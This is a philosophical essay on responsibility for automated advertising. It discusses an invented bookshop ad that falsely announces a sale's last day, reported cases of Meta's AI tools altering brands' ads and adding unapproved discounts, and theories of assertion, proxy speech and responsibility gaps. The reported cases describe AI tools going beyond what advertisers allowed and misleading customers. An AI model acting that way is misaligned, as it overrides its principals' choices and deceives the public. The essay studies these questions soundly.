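Goffman's idea of a principal also combines believing the words with being committed to them, since the two usually go together. The owner doesn't believe that the sale is ending, so text B doesn't report her beliefs. That alone doesn't free her from it, because we hold a liar to what he says even though he doesn't believe it. We therefore have to ask whether the owner is committed to text B, whatever she believes.

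### Can software assert anything?

To assert something is, roughly, to present it as true and become answerable for its truth. If the generator asserted that the sale was ending, the false statement would already have a speaker, and we might not need to attribute it to the owner.

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a machine that prints out the information it holds. He denied that it makes assertions in the full sense, because it can't decide to say something it doesn't believe. By this standard, the campaign agent comes closer to making assertions than Williams's machine does, because it contradicted its own records. The bookshop's generator had no information about the sale, so it could be neither sincere nor insincere.

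Philip Nickel started from Williams's machine in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, a 2013 paper about programs that generate language. He argued that such programs can compose original messages suited to new situations, and can even simulate speaker meaning (what a speaker means by the words, beyond what the words mean). But he thought this left open who, if anyone, is responsible for the speech. He proposed treating it as proxy speech, in which law or convention assigns responsibility to someone other than the system that produced the words.

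Nickel wrote before large language models, whose fluency has made some philosophers more willing to call the machine a speaker. In *AI Assertion*, Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the people it deals with can sanction it. They argue that models trained only to predict text fail the first requirement, and that models trained further to give correct answers may meet it but still fail the second.

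The bookshop's generator probably fails both. Its further training rewarded it for phrases that draw clicks, so its outputs aren't for describing the shop correctly. Customers who feel cheated can stop trusting the shop, which will suffer for it, but they can't similarly make the generator suffer or lose its good name. Engineers can retrain a model that writes falsehoods, which changes what it will write. Editing a cookery book also changes its contents, and we don't think of that as penalising the book.

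Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne take a middle position in *Chatting with bots* (2024). They find the arguments on both sides weighty and suggest that chatbots make proto-assertions, an early form of assertion also found in children who are still learning to talk. They reject the proxy view of chatbots. One reason to doubt it is that a chatbot will talk about almost anything, including subjects on which its developer has no position. This objection is weaker for advertising, where the words usually concern one named firm and its goods, and the firm pays for people to see them.

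In *What Might Machines Mean?* (2022), Mitchell Green and Jan Michel argue that machines characteristically speak as proxies for people. They extend the theory of speech acts to recorded and conditional ones. A shopkeeper who records "we're closed on Sundays" on an answering machine tells this to everyone who calls, even if she is asleep when they do. If she programs a message saying "the sale ends today" to go out only on the last day, she makes a conditional assertion in advance. If the condition is met, she has told her customers something true without doing anything further.

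Text B doesn't fit this model well. The owner didn't choose the words or set any condition under which they should go out. The system's only condition was that B get more clicks than A. If she made a conditional assertion at all, its content was whatever turned out to be popular, and it is hard to see how anyone could present that as true.

### A sentence the owner would reject

The proxy view is more plausible if we think of a human spokesman. A firm doesn't approve each of his sentences, and he can commit it to a statement its directors would have worded differently or not made at all. His words still count as the firm's because it gave him the job of speaking for it and he was doing that job.

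The system can speak for the bookshop owner in text B even if she would have rejected the text at once had she seen it. If it spoke for her only when she would accept what it produced, then by the same rule no firm would be committed to anything its spokesman said that it later regretted. Readers also couldn't rely on any advertisement, because they can't know what its owner would privately have accepted.

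Treating everything the system publishes through the owner's account as her assertion would go too far the other way. If the system had written that she was a thief, it would be absurd to say that she had confessed.

I think the best version of the proxy view is that a statement commits the shop when readers could reasonably understand it as the kind she put the system in a position to make for her. She let the system write advertisements for her shop and run them without approval, and shop advertisements often mention when a sale ends. So text B commits the shop even though she would have rejected it, but the confession would not commit it.

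This doesn't make the owner a liar, because a liar has to say something she believes to be false, and the owner didn't know that anyone was reading about a last day. The shop can have told its customers something false without the owner having lied to them. Her commitment mostly affects what she should do once she finds out. She then owes people a correction, whereas a passer-by who noticed the mistake would not. If she leaves text B running because it brings in customers, she has adopted the sentence, and what she is doing becomes hard to distinguish from lying.

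A sceptic could object that this isn't assertion. Nobody presented anything as true when text B appeared, so we have shown only that the shop has to deal with the consequences. I think this is partly right. The proxy view is much better at explaining who is committed to the words than at identifying who asserted them. But the same is true of the bank balance, and customers seem to rely on it without trouble because it commits the bank, even though no one in particular has asserted it.

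### Snag Tights and "It isn't us"

In *Meta is auto-generating AI ads for its advertisers* (Parisi, 2026), Brie Read, chief executive of the British clothing brand Snag Tights, said customers had begun complaining about strange advertisements from the brand. Snag says it never uses generative AI in its creative work. According to Read, Meta had made the strange advertisements by altering Snag's own. One showed a woman with three legs, and others made larger models thinner or replaced Black models with white women.

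In February 2026 Snag posted on Facebook about advertisements that looked "off" or had an AI sheen, according to Marketing Brew's *Meta's AI push has made its way into ad creative*. "It isn't us," Snag told customers. The post added, "We have opted out of every single AI feature we possibly can." Read told Parisi that Meta was nevertheless using AI to alter 5% of an advertiser's ads.

In Goffman's terms, Snag was denying that it was the author or the principal. It has a better case than the bookshop owner, who left automatic text on. If a newspaper added a sentence to a paid notice after the advertiser had told it to change nothing, we'd say that the newspaper had put words in the advertiser's mouth. The added sentence would seem to have a principal, but the firm named in the notice wouldn't have taken the position it expressed.

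Still, readers could see Snag's name but not its settings, and they complained to Snag. Read seems to think that a brand can't simply disown what appears under its name. She told Marketing Brew that if a picture shows a product that doesn't exist, "you're effectively scamming the customer". Snag posted that people shouldn't take the altered pictures as coming from the brand, but this couldn't help anyone who had already relied on one.

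Meta's spokeswoman, Simone Levien, declined to comment on the record about specific cases, but said that advertisers could opt out of AI creative testing in their account settings and were "always in control of their experience". Snag may have missed that setting among the many others. Read said that Meta turned the tests off for Snag's account after the brand asked. She had told Parisi that Meta said it had turned the feature off for all advertisers, but Levien's statement suggests that the tests continued elsewhere.

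Other advertisers have described similar trouble. The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools*, citing a Business Insider investigation, reports that the outdoor retailer REI said Meta had "auto-enrolled" it in a feature that produced a picture of a bicycle with two handlebars. *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the case most similar to text B, in which Meta's tools reportedly offered customers discounts even though promotions were turned off. An invented discount is especially awkward because a customer may expect the shop to honour it.

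| Case | What the software added | Had the advertiser allowed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bookshop (invented) | A false last day of the sale | Yes, by leaving automatic text on |
| Snag Tights | Altered models and images | No, according to Snag |
| REI | A bicycle with two handlebars | Only through automatic enrolment, according to REI |
| Reported discounts | Offers the advertisers had not approved | No, promotions were off |

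An advertiser who leaves a setting on hasn't always meaningfully agreed to it. In *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools* (Gray, 2026), Susan Harangi of the agency Edge Marketing says that Meta switches on some of its AI changes by default and can later apply new ones to advertisements already running. An advertiser might therefore approve every word of an advertisement on Monday and be running a different one by Friday. If the bookshop owner knew about automatic text and left it on to save herself work, the shop is fairly clearly the principal of text B. If she had never heard of the feature, she is closer to Snag's position.

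### Can a contract decide whose words they are?

Meta has responded to such complaints by saying that advertisers are responsible for checking the results. In October 2026 it proposed contract terms that went further. Rijo (2026), in *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits*, cites the trade magazine Adweek's finding that a new "AI Features" section of Meta's Commercial Terms would make advertisers "solely responsible" for what those features create or change, including features that Meta itself turns on.

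Earlier wording quoted by Adweek already made advertisers, not Meta, responsible for their use of the AI tools' output. It provided that an advertiser "may choose" to use the tools at its sole discretion, which assumes that someone decided to use them. The proposed section would have applied even to an advertiser who had not chosen to use them. A Meta spokesperson told Adweek that the company was merging its existing AI advertising terms into its main ones.

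The proposed terms have not come into force. Meta planned to introduce them on 30 October, postponed them to 20 November, and then paused the change in early November, leaving the existing rules in place (Southern, *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*, 2026; The Express Tribune, *Meta pauses planned terms updates, keeps existing rules in place*, 2026). *I Almost Told The Reporter There Was Nothing Here* (Legal 500, 2026), a lawyer's article of 23 November, describes the pause as indefinite and attributes it to objections to a different clause, which would have let Meta crawl businesses' websites and use what it found. The pause therefore doesn't show that Meta has changed its mind about who should answer for AI errors.

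Even if the terms come into force, they won't settle whose statement an altered advertisement is. They are an agreement between Meta and the advertiser, and the person reading the advertisement isn't a party to it. A car insurer agrees to pay for a crash without becoming the driver. Likewise, if Meta agreed with the bookshop to bear all losses from AI errors, the same generator would still compose the same sentences in the shop's name.

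Meta's terms seem to allow for doubt about who is the author of what an AI system writes. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* explains that a separate set of terms covers Business Agents, AI systems that talk to a firm's customers. These terms require the firm to indemnify Meta, which means covering Meta's losses and legal costs if someone brings a claim over what an agent wrote. Meta would hardly need this promise if its contracts had already settled that the words were the firm's alone, but a court or an injured customer might disagree.

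A contract could grant authority to speak as well as assign risk. Nickel's proxy speech depends on law or convention, and an advertiser could sign a document authorising Meta to make factual claims in its name without consulting it. The advertiser would then have agreed in advance to be the principal. A clause that only assigns risk is much weaker evidence of such an agreement, because I might accept the risk that guests will break my windows without authorising them to do it.

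It is also unclear whether the advertiser has agreed to the contract. Under Meta's proposal, a business would accept the new terms by continuing to use Meta's products, without signing or clicking anything. Legal 500 points out that changed terms bind a customer only with proper notice and assent, and cites *Douglas v. Talk America*, a 2007 American case. A telephone company had added new terms to the contract on its website, and an appeals court held that a customer who kept using the service without receiving notice wasn't bound by them. An advertiser may therefore have seen neither the advertisement nor the contract that could commit it to that advertisement.

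### Who composed it, and whose choice was it?

American courts have considered two versions of the authorship question in cases that weren't about advertising. In copyright cases, they ask who created a work, which is close to asking who its author is in Goffman's sense. In free speech cases, they sometimes ask whether a selection of material expresses anyone's choice, which is closer to asking whether it has a principal.

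The leading copyright case is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named his system, the Creativity Machine, as its author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal, holding that copyright requires a work to be authored in the first instance by a human. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the ruling stands.

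The appeals court relied mainly on how the Copyright Act uses the word "author". Under the Act, authors own property, have heirs, sign documents and have lifespans that determine how long copyright lasts, none of which makes sense for a machine. Thaler also pointed to the rule on works made for hire, which treats an employer as the author of what an employee creates. The court replied that an employer can be considered the author of a work it didn't create, but a human must still have created it. The court didn't decide whether building and using the machine could make Thaler himself the author, because he had given up that argument earlier.

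The second part of the Copyright Office's report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025, concluded that with current technology, prompts alone don't give a user enough control to be the author of the result. In one example, a user asked for a picture of a cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The system supplied the breed, the pose and a stray human hand holding the paper, none of which the user had asked for. The Office also thought that picking one result from many uncontrolled options doesn't make someone its author. But a person can have copyright in her own words where they remain recognisable in the output, or in her creative changes to it.

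On these principles nobody is the author of text B, since the owner chose a goal and left a setting on. (Copyright doesn't protect short phrases, so anyone could copy "last day of the sale" even if she had written it. A full page of AI-written advertising text would be a better test.) But the lack of an author has very little bearing on whether she is committed to what the text says. Copyright law determines who may stop others from copying a work, and a firm can be committed to a statement that anyone is free to copy.

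In *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided in July 2024, the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws restricting how large platforms remove or rank their users' posts. The majority explained that a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards can be expression that the First Amendment protects. It did not address whether that protection covers feeds that respond only to what users do online, and the Court sent both cases back to the lower courts.

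Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with the majority but wrote separately about automation. If people decide to exclude posts supporting some position and build an algorithm to find them, she thought, the algorithm carries out their choice even when no person reviews what it deletes. But a platform's owners might ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave the tool to determine what is hateful. Barrett asked whether a human would then have made an "inherently expressive" choice. She also doubted that an algorithm showing each user whatever it predicts the user will like would have the same protection. She didn't answer these questions, and no other justice joined her opinion.

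The bookshop optimiser closely resembles the algorithm that shows people what they will probably like. The owner expressed no view about what her advertisements should say, and the system picked text B by counting clicks. On Barrett's reasoning, it is doubtful that this selection expressed anything on her behalf. If she had told the system to push text A because she wanted to sound honest, it would have been carrying out her choice.

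A federal judge in Florida has since taken up Barrett's doubts in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued the maker of a chatbot over her son's suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 the judge said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech.

These doubts don't give the bookshop a defence. Barrett was asking whether a person's choice deserves protection from the government, whereas the customer wants to know whether she can hold the shop to what it advertised. The less the owner chose, the weaker the owner's claim that text B was her own expression. But the customer had just as much reason to rely on it, because all she could see was an advertisement in the shop's name.

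## Are the people who deploy it responsible for what they did not choose?

A customer who makes a wasted trip to the bookshop may accept that text B commits the shop and still wonder whether its owner did anything wrong. The owner chose to advertise, chose clicks as the goal and left automatic text on, but neither she nor anyone at the platform chose to announce the last day of a sale. If people are to blame only for what they choose, nobody is to blame for text B, even though a person who knowingly wrote the same false text would be.

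### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would produce more and more cases of this kind. He started from how we assign responsibility for ordinary things. If someone burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. Everyone knows roughly what a candle does, so the person who lights one can control it, but he can't control whether it explodes.

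Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory don't fit this pattern. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually fall to a minimum, but it couldn't have predicted this wait because the system had since changed its own settings. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, and Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame people for errors they couldn't control.

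Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, makes explicit some steps that Matthias leaves in the background. If we add them, the argument is:

1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. Learning systems sometimes cause harm that neither their makers nor their users could control or foresee.
3. It makes no sense to blame the systems themselves, because they aren't moral agents.
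4. So there is nobody we can fairly blame for that harm.
5. Some of that harm seems to call for blame all the same.

A responsibility gap needs both 4 and 5. Without 5, we would have an accident. Matthias gives the example of a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute radio delay, and loses it in a hole. He thinks nobody is responsible for the loss and society bears the cost.

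Text B seems to fit premise 2, since nobody could have predicted that exact sentence. But people could easily have predicted that a generator trained to win clicks would sometimes write something untrue, so much depends on what premise 1 requires them to foresee. Matthias doesn't think statistical knowledge is enough. In a note he says that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, this doesn't guarantee against errors or help settle who is responsible for them. In another note he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such lifts without proper warnings, but he calls this a different point. That point may matter most for text B, because the owner and the platform made their most important choices before the sentence existed.

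### Control without choosing the details

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, rejects premise 2 for most of the machines we use. He imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The robbery was the adult's idea, but the child holds the gun and does most of the work while the adult supervises. We would hold the adult responsible. Nyholm thinks automated cars and military robots are like the child in this respect. They act together with people who set their goals, monitor their performance, and can stop or update them. He thinks this gives those people enough control to be responsible, even if nobody chooses each movement.

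Two companies took opposite positions after crashes in 2016. When one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus, Google said, "We clearly bear some responsibility." When a man died in a Tesla on autopilot, Tesla said the customer is "always in control and responsible". Meta's spokeswoman used almost the same words in response to Snag Tights' complaints. Nyholm's account supports Tesla's position if the customer really is supervising, and a driver who watches the road and is ready to take over may be. The bookshop owner could have stopped the whole campaign at any time, but she wasn't supervising text B in this sense because she didn't know it existed.

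Nyholm suggests identifying the most responsible human by asking who can stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it, and who understands roughly how it works. In the bookshop case, both the owner and the platform meet some of these criteria. The owner can stop the campaign, and the system pursues the clicks she asked for. The platform can also stop it, sees how each text performs, and understands the system much better than she does. Nyholm describes a similar split for a privately owned car, where the traveller sets the goal and the car company determines how the car achieves it. He leaves open which of them is more responsible. He adds that some responsibilities come from ownership or from a person's role, which may matter for an owner who has little direct control.

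Köhler agrees that these machines act under supervision but denies that people act *together* with them. On Bratman's account of shared action, two agents go for a walk together only if each intends that they both do so and intends to fit their plans to the other's. A passenger may intend to use a car to get home while the car aims only to reach an address. The bookshop optimiser fits Bratman's account even less, since nothing in it represents the owner or her plans. Köhler thinks the adult in the robbery is responsible simply because he used the child as an instrument.

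### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, accept that responsibility requires control but think engineers can design systems to preserve it. On their view, premise 2 describes badly designed systems, not learning systems in general. They began with autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners wanted these to stay under "meaningful human control" but lacked a detailed theory of what that means.

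They propose two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Tracing requires that we can always trace what the system does to at least one person involved in designing or using it who is in a position to understand what it can do.

The bookshop's system clearly fails the tracking condition. Neither a relevant reason (advertisements should be true) nor a relevant fact (the sale isn't ending) affected what the system showed. Tracing is harder to judge. We can follow text B back to the owner's settings and to the engineers' training procedure, but the owner may not understand what the generator tends to write, and the engineers know nothing about her sale.

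Neither condition requires a person to approve every advertisement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that a human "in the loop" may have no real control, for example if the job is to press a button by reflex when a light goes on. An owner who had to approve 500 versions of an advertisement in one morning would be in much the same position. It would probably work better if she entered the date the sale ends and the platform blocked any text that gave a different one. The system would then track the fact that matters, even if she read none of the texts.

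If a platform releases a system without anything like this, someone may still be to blame for what the system does, because they released it in that state. We blame a drunk driver for a crash even though he couldn't steer properly at the time, because he chose to drink before driving. Porter, in a thesis on unforeseen harms from autonomous systems, similarly traces responsibility to the people who decided to delegate the task.

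### Using something you can't predict

Köhler's own view is that AI systems are instruments, and that we already have rules for using instruments that act. A police force that uses attack dogs has to train them, keep them under reasonable control, and keep them away from bystanders. Someone who sells such a dog has to warn the buyer about the risks. Whoever neglects these duties is responsible if the dog bites a passer-by, even though nobody could have predicted that particular bite. Köhler thinks the makers and users of AI systems should meet stricter standards, because they have more control over a system than a trainer has over a dog.

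This reply rejects premise 1 if the premise requires people to foresee the particular harm in order to be responsible for it. Köhler thinks that being able to foresee the risk is often enough. He sees no moral difference between using a dog and using a machine that behaves randomly if each has a 5% chance of hurting a bystander. Unpredictability can even make the user more blameworthy. A chess program whose moves nobody can predict is harmless, but it would be reckless to send an armed robot into battle without knowing what it will do.

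Köhler says that if the risk was low, the possible harm was minor and everyone took due care, we should treat any harm that results as an accident. He accepts that nobody is to blame in these cases, but he denies that anybody ought to be, so he rejects premise 5 for them.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He describes moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process that can take in new technologies. This weakens the inference from "there is nobody we can fairly blame" to "there is nobody responsible", because holding someone responsible can involve much more than blame. The customer can ask the bookshop owner how the false notice appeared, and the owner can find out, explain it, apologise and switch the feature off. All of this makes sense before anyone decides whether the owner controlled the wording.

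Tigard's point may not satisfy Matthias, who worried that we would blame people unfairly for what their machines do. A flexible practice can be unfair if it lets us blame whoever is nearest. Tigard's point is more convincing about explanations and apologies than about blame, because we still need to find a fault before we blame someone.

### Does the machine's agency reduce its user's?

The argument for a responsibility gap is appealing partly because it treats agency as a fixed quantity, so that any agency the machine gains is taken from its user. Matthias writes that the designer of a learning machine "gradually transfers this control to the machine itself". Nyholm quotes the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who says we can assume that when a person uses an automated car, "all agency is entirely transferred to the machine".

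This is partly right about control over details. An owner who leaves the writing of advertisements to software doesn't decide what each one says. But her responsibility doesn't have to shrink in proportion. Suppose the bookshop owner tells a sales assistant to get people through the door and adds that she doesn't care how, and he puts a false notice in the window. He is to blame for the notice because he could have refused, but that doesn't make the owner any less to blame for giving an instruction that invited it. Compensation is different, because what one person pays reduces what the other owes. If the customer wasted $4 on the bus and the assistant pays $3 of it, the owner owes only $1.

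A company and its staff can also both be agents. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that groups can be agents. According to Köhler, they require an agent to represent how things are, have states that specify how things should be, and act when the two don't match. A company can do this through its sales reports, targets and decisions, and its employees remain agents while they work there.

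A company can even be at fault in a way that none of its managers is. For example, three managers at the platform might vote on whether to check advertisements against the dates of sales. The check is worth having only if false deadlines are common and it would catch them.

| | Are false deadlines common? | Would the check work? | Vote on the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager 1 | Yes | Yes | For |
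| Manager 2 | Yes | No | Against |
| Manager 3 | No | Yes | Against |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Against |

Each manager votes consistently with their own beliefs. Most managers believe that false deadlines are common, and most believe that the check would work, yet the company rejects it. We can criticise the company for ignoring these majorities and also ask whether each manager examined the evidence carefully. Neither criticism makes the other unnecessary.

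Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, take a similar view of AI. They treat agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it if its operators give it a goal without saying how to reach it, and if it affects the world without a person intervening, behaves as though designed to achieve something measurable, and plans ahead. The bookshop's system has a fair amount of agency by these standards, although it doesn't plan. Chan and colleagues say that calling a system an agent "in no way shifts moral responsibility from humans onto that system". They point out that employers can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm.

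They are right that the label changes nothing, but the argument for a responsibility gap can still hold. Matthias can say that responsibility disappears, rather than moving to the machine, because the owner has lost control and the machine can't take the blame. To answer him, we have to find a fault of the owner's own, and the comparison with hiring suggests some. An employer may be at fault for hiring someone dishonest, for paying him by results without caring how he gets them, or for never checking what the employee puts in the shop window.

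Another agent's decision does sometimes reduce our responsibility. Someone who lends his car to a sober and reliable friend is not usually to blame if she robs a bank with it, because he had good reason to trust her to make decent decisions. The bookshop owner has no such reason to trust an optimiser, which can't tell a true notice from a false one, so she needs to take more care with it than she would with a good assistant. This might change if AI systems became responsible agents. List argues that free will, which many people consider a precondition of moral responsibility, is much less far-fetched in AI than we might expect. But a responsible system could also be to blame, as the sales assistant was, without making its owner any less so.

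### Four versions of the bookshop case

The original case doesn't say what the owner knew about automatic text or why she left it on, and whether she is at fault depends on both. The same is true of the platform. In the table, intent means acting in order to bring about the false claims. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and negligence means missing a risk that a reasonably careful person would have noticed. The law also uses these words but applies its own tests.

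| False claims | The owner | The platform | What this supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | Leaves automatic text on so that it will invent deadlines | Keeps the feature because invented deadlines bring in clicks | Intent |
| Known to be likely | Has seen it invent offers before and uses it again | Sees the pattern in complaints and changes nothing | Recklessness |
| Easy to discover | Never opens the preview | Never checks a sample of the texts | Negligence |
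| Impossible to discover in advance | Has no preview, no warning and no earlier trouble | Runs careful tests that show nothing wrong | A duty to repair, without blame |

An owner who uses the system to get false deadlines intends them, even if she doesn't know what they will say. Similarly, a landlord who pays someone to frighten his tenants intends to frighten them, even if he lets that person choose the method. An owner who switched the feature on only to save time doesn't intend a false deadline, even if she would be delighted to see one, but she is reckless if she thinks false claims are likely.

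Recklessness is where the statistical knowledge that Matthias set aside matters most. Say the owner knows that about one campaign in twenty contains a false offer, and she runs twenty campaigns a year. If the campaigns are independent, the chance of at least one false offer is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

She can foresee that something like text B will probably appear by the end of the year, even if she can't foresee text B itself. Whether it is reckless to carry on depends on how bad the results could be and how easily she could prevent them. A wasted trip to a bookshop is a small harm, but she could prevent it with little effort by reading a few advertisements.

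The negligent owner is harder to fit into Matthias's argument. She never thought about false claims, so if premise 1 requires people to know the relevant facts, we can't blame her. But then we couldn't blame a cook who serves peanuts to a guest without asking about allergies. If we still want to blame people for carelessness, the premise has to count what they could easily have found out. How easy it was matters a good deal. If the platform switched on automatic text without telling the owner, and she would have had to find one setting among dozens, her case is close to the version in which she couldn't have known. REI said the feature that produced its odd bicycle had been switched on without its being told.

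In that version the owner is not to blame, but she still has a responsibility to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes looking back to find out who was at fault from looking ahead to what someone ought to do. A man who faints and knocks over his neighbour's flowerpot has done nothing wrong, but he would normally offer to replace it. The owner likewise owes people a correction, because the shop is committed to text B, and she owes an apology to anyone who hurried in. She may also not stay blameless for long. Once the first customer complains, she knows about the notice, and if she then leaves it running, she moves up the table.

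### What the platform could have known

The platform can't claim ignorance as easily as an advertiser can, because it can check far more campaigns. Suppose one campaign in a thousand contains a false deadline. An advertiser who runs ten campaigns has only about a 1% chance that any of them contains one. If the platform checked 5,000 campaigns at random, it would find five on average and would have more than a 99% chance of finding at least one.

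The platform also chose how to train the generator and which goals advertisers can select, and it can change both for every advertiser at once. Matthias himself seems to have moved toward holding platforms responsible. The Irish Times (2023) reported his view that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

The platform knows that its generator tends to write deadlines, but only the owner knows when her sale ends. "Last day of the sale" is true for some shops and false for others, so even a careful engineer couldn't tell from the words alone. Neither the platform nor the owner recognised the falsehood because neither had both pieces of information. The platform could easily have asked for the end date, and if it had reason to expect false deadlines, not asking looks like negligence. If the owner was negligent, it was in not reading an advertisement that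 only she could have recognised as false.

### Many shops with little control

The best remaining case for a responsibility gap is a hypothetical one with no platform, in which 100,000 small shops use a free text generator on their own computers. Its makers tested it properly, released it with sensible warnings, and have since moved on to other work. Each shop checks a few of its advertisements and finds nothing wrong, but misses one with a false deadline, which wastes a minute for each of ten people. Together the shops waste a million minutes, nearly two years, and nobody can see the total.

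None of the shopkeepers intended this, and they all took reasonable care. If each is blameless for ten lost minutes, it is hard to see how they could together be to blame for two lost years. If each was instead slightly careless, they are all slightly to blame, but nothing any of them did seems proportionate to the result. Blaming the shopkeepers as a group doesn't help much. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a paper which argues that people who develop an AI system are connected only by their involvement with a machine, which isn't enough to make them a group that can answer for what it does. The shopkeepers have never met, so they are even less of a group.

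Köhler could call this an accident that happened 100,000 times. But all the shops gained from using the generator, and it would be odd if the people who lost time had to bear the whole loss. Nyholm discusses a proposal by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin for automated cars that might fit this case better. They treat everyone who uses such cars as a community that creates a risk, and would make its members pay for accidents through compulsory insurance or a tax. The driver whose car hits someone took the same risk as all the others and was merely unlucky. Nyholm points out that such payments may not satisfy people who want someone punished.

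Insurance would compensate people for the wasted time without blaming anyone. Whether that leaves a responsibility gap depends on premise 5, and it isn't obvious that many small, innocent mistakes call for blame. Someone still needs to prevent them from happening again, which no single shopkeeper can do. A trade association or a regulator could collect the complaints and publish the total. Shopkeepers who then kept using the generator without checking its deadlines could no longer say they had no way of knowing about the mistakes.

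## Do people blame the machine, and does delegation change what they ask for?

When a customer who has wasted a trip to the bookshop learns that software wrote text B, she may be more forgiving because nobody there meant to mislead her, or less forgiving because nobody checked the text. Marketing researchers have tested which reaction is more common. Other researchers have studied whether people in the owner's position cheat more when a machine does it for them.

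### When an algorithm makes the mistake

Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, report eight experiments on how people judge a brand after an error, depending on whether they are told that an algorithm or people made it. In the experiment closest to the bookshop case, 157 American adults read that an electronics retailer had advertised a Covid-19 appeal with a headline about destroying "the Chinese Virus", then apologised and changed it. They could donate part of their 150-cent fee to the World Health Organization through the retailer. Those told that algorithms had designed the advertisement gave an average of 21 cents, compared with 8 cents among those told that managers had designed it.

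In another experiment, 177 students copied out a newspaper article and then heard that a glitch had lost their work. When the administrator blamed an algorithm, 64% agreed to redo the task, compared with 42% when the administrator blamed human error. Across the experiments, the basic advantage of an algorithm's error over a human one was usually between a quarter and half of a standard deviation, which is small to moderate. A preliminary study found no clear difference when nothing had gone wrong, so the advantage wasn't just a general preference for firms that use algorithms.

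Srinivasan and Abi attribute the result to perceived agency, the capacity people think something has to intend and to act. If people think an algorithm has less agency than an employee, they will hold the algorithm less responsible and may then think less badly of the brand. Srinivasan and Abi tested this on 251 adults who read about a defect in Fiat Chrysler cars. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the algorithm's agency at 3.65 and the employees' at 4.87. They also held the algorithm less responsible than the employees (4.53 against 5.11).

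The full results fit this explanation less well than the averages do. Participants rated the brand 0.42 points higher after an algorithm's error, but the path from agency through responsibility accounts for only about 0.13 of that. Participants who saw more agency in the source of the error also tended to think better of the brand, other things being equal. According to the paper's coefficients, the algorithm's lower agency reduced the brand's rating by about 0.38 points through this second path. Counting both paths, the algorithm's lower agency should have hurt the brand, so something the experiment didn't measure must explain most of the forgiveness.

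How forgiving people are also depends on what they hear about the algorithm and its task. Higher numbers in this table mean a better opinion of the brand or institution.

| What participants read | After an algorithm's error | After a human error |
|---|---|---|
| Bad investments, by an unnamed algorithm | 4.25 | 3.63 |
| Bad investments, by an algorithm named Charles | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| Offensive tweets, chosen by an algorithm | 4.76 | 4.20 |
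| Offensive tweets, chosen by an algorithm that learns from data | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| Bad fashion advice, without a conversation | 3.82 | 3.37 |
| Bad fashion advice, after a conversation | 3.41 | 3.48 |
| Unfair university admissions, through test scores | 4.46 | 3.99 |
| Unfair university admissions, through personality ratings | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| Car defect, with a promise of more technological supervision | 4.71 | 4.15 |
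| Car defect, with a promise of more human supervision | 4.13 | 4.63 |

The algorithm lost its advantage when it had a human name, learned from data, or conversed with the customer. In two cases the advantage reversed. People judged the university more harshly when an algorithm misjudged personality than when employees did, and they judged the carmaker more harshly for an algorithm's error if the company promised more human supervision afterwards. Perhaps that promise reminded them that nobody had been supervising the algorithm before. Srinivasan and Abi advise firms not to publicise human supervision in such cases, though they grant that it may fix the algorithm.

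It is hard to tell from this how customers would judge the bookshop. Its software learns from data, which should remove the advantage, and writing an advertisement is arguably a matter of taste, which could reverse it. But the Covid-19 appeal was also an advertisement, and people were kinder about the algorithm in that case. They also don't seem to have thought that it acted alone. When asked how far a human had caused the error, participants who had read about algorithms gave an average of 5.8 out of 7, against 6.3 for the rest.

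Srinivasan and Abi note that they studied single errors and didn't separate blame for the algorithm from blame for its designer or the company that chose to use it. The experiments also predate ChatGPT. Participants had to read that an algorithm learned from data, which many people would now take for granted, so the results are best treated as evidence of attitudes around 2020.

### Does an AI seem to have motives?

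People may trust software more than a person if they think it has nothing to gain. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, asked 299 people about a bank that had put either an AI or a human in charge of upholding its ethical rules. Participants suspected the AI of fewer ulterior motives than the human (3.02 against 4.36 on a seven-point scale) and rated the arrangement about 0.7 standard deviations higher when the AI was in charge. In a similar experiment about athletic shoes, the effect on willingness to buy was smaller, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

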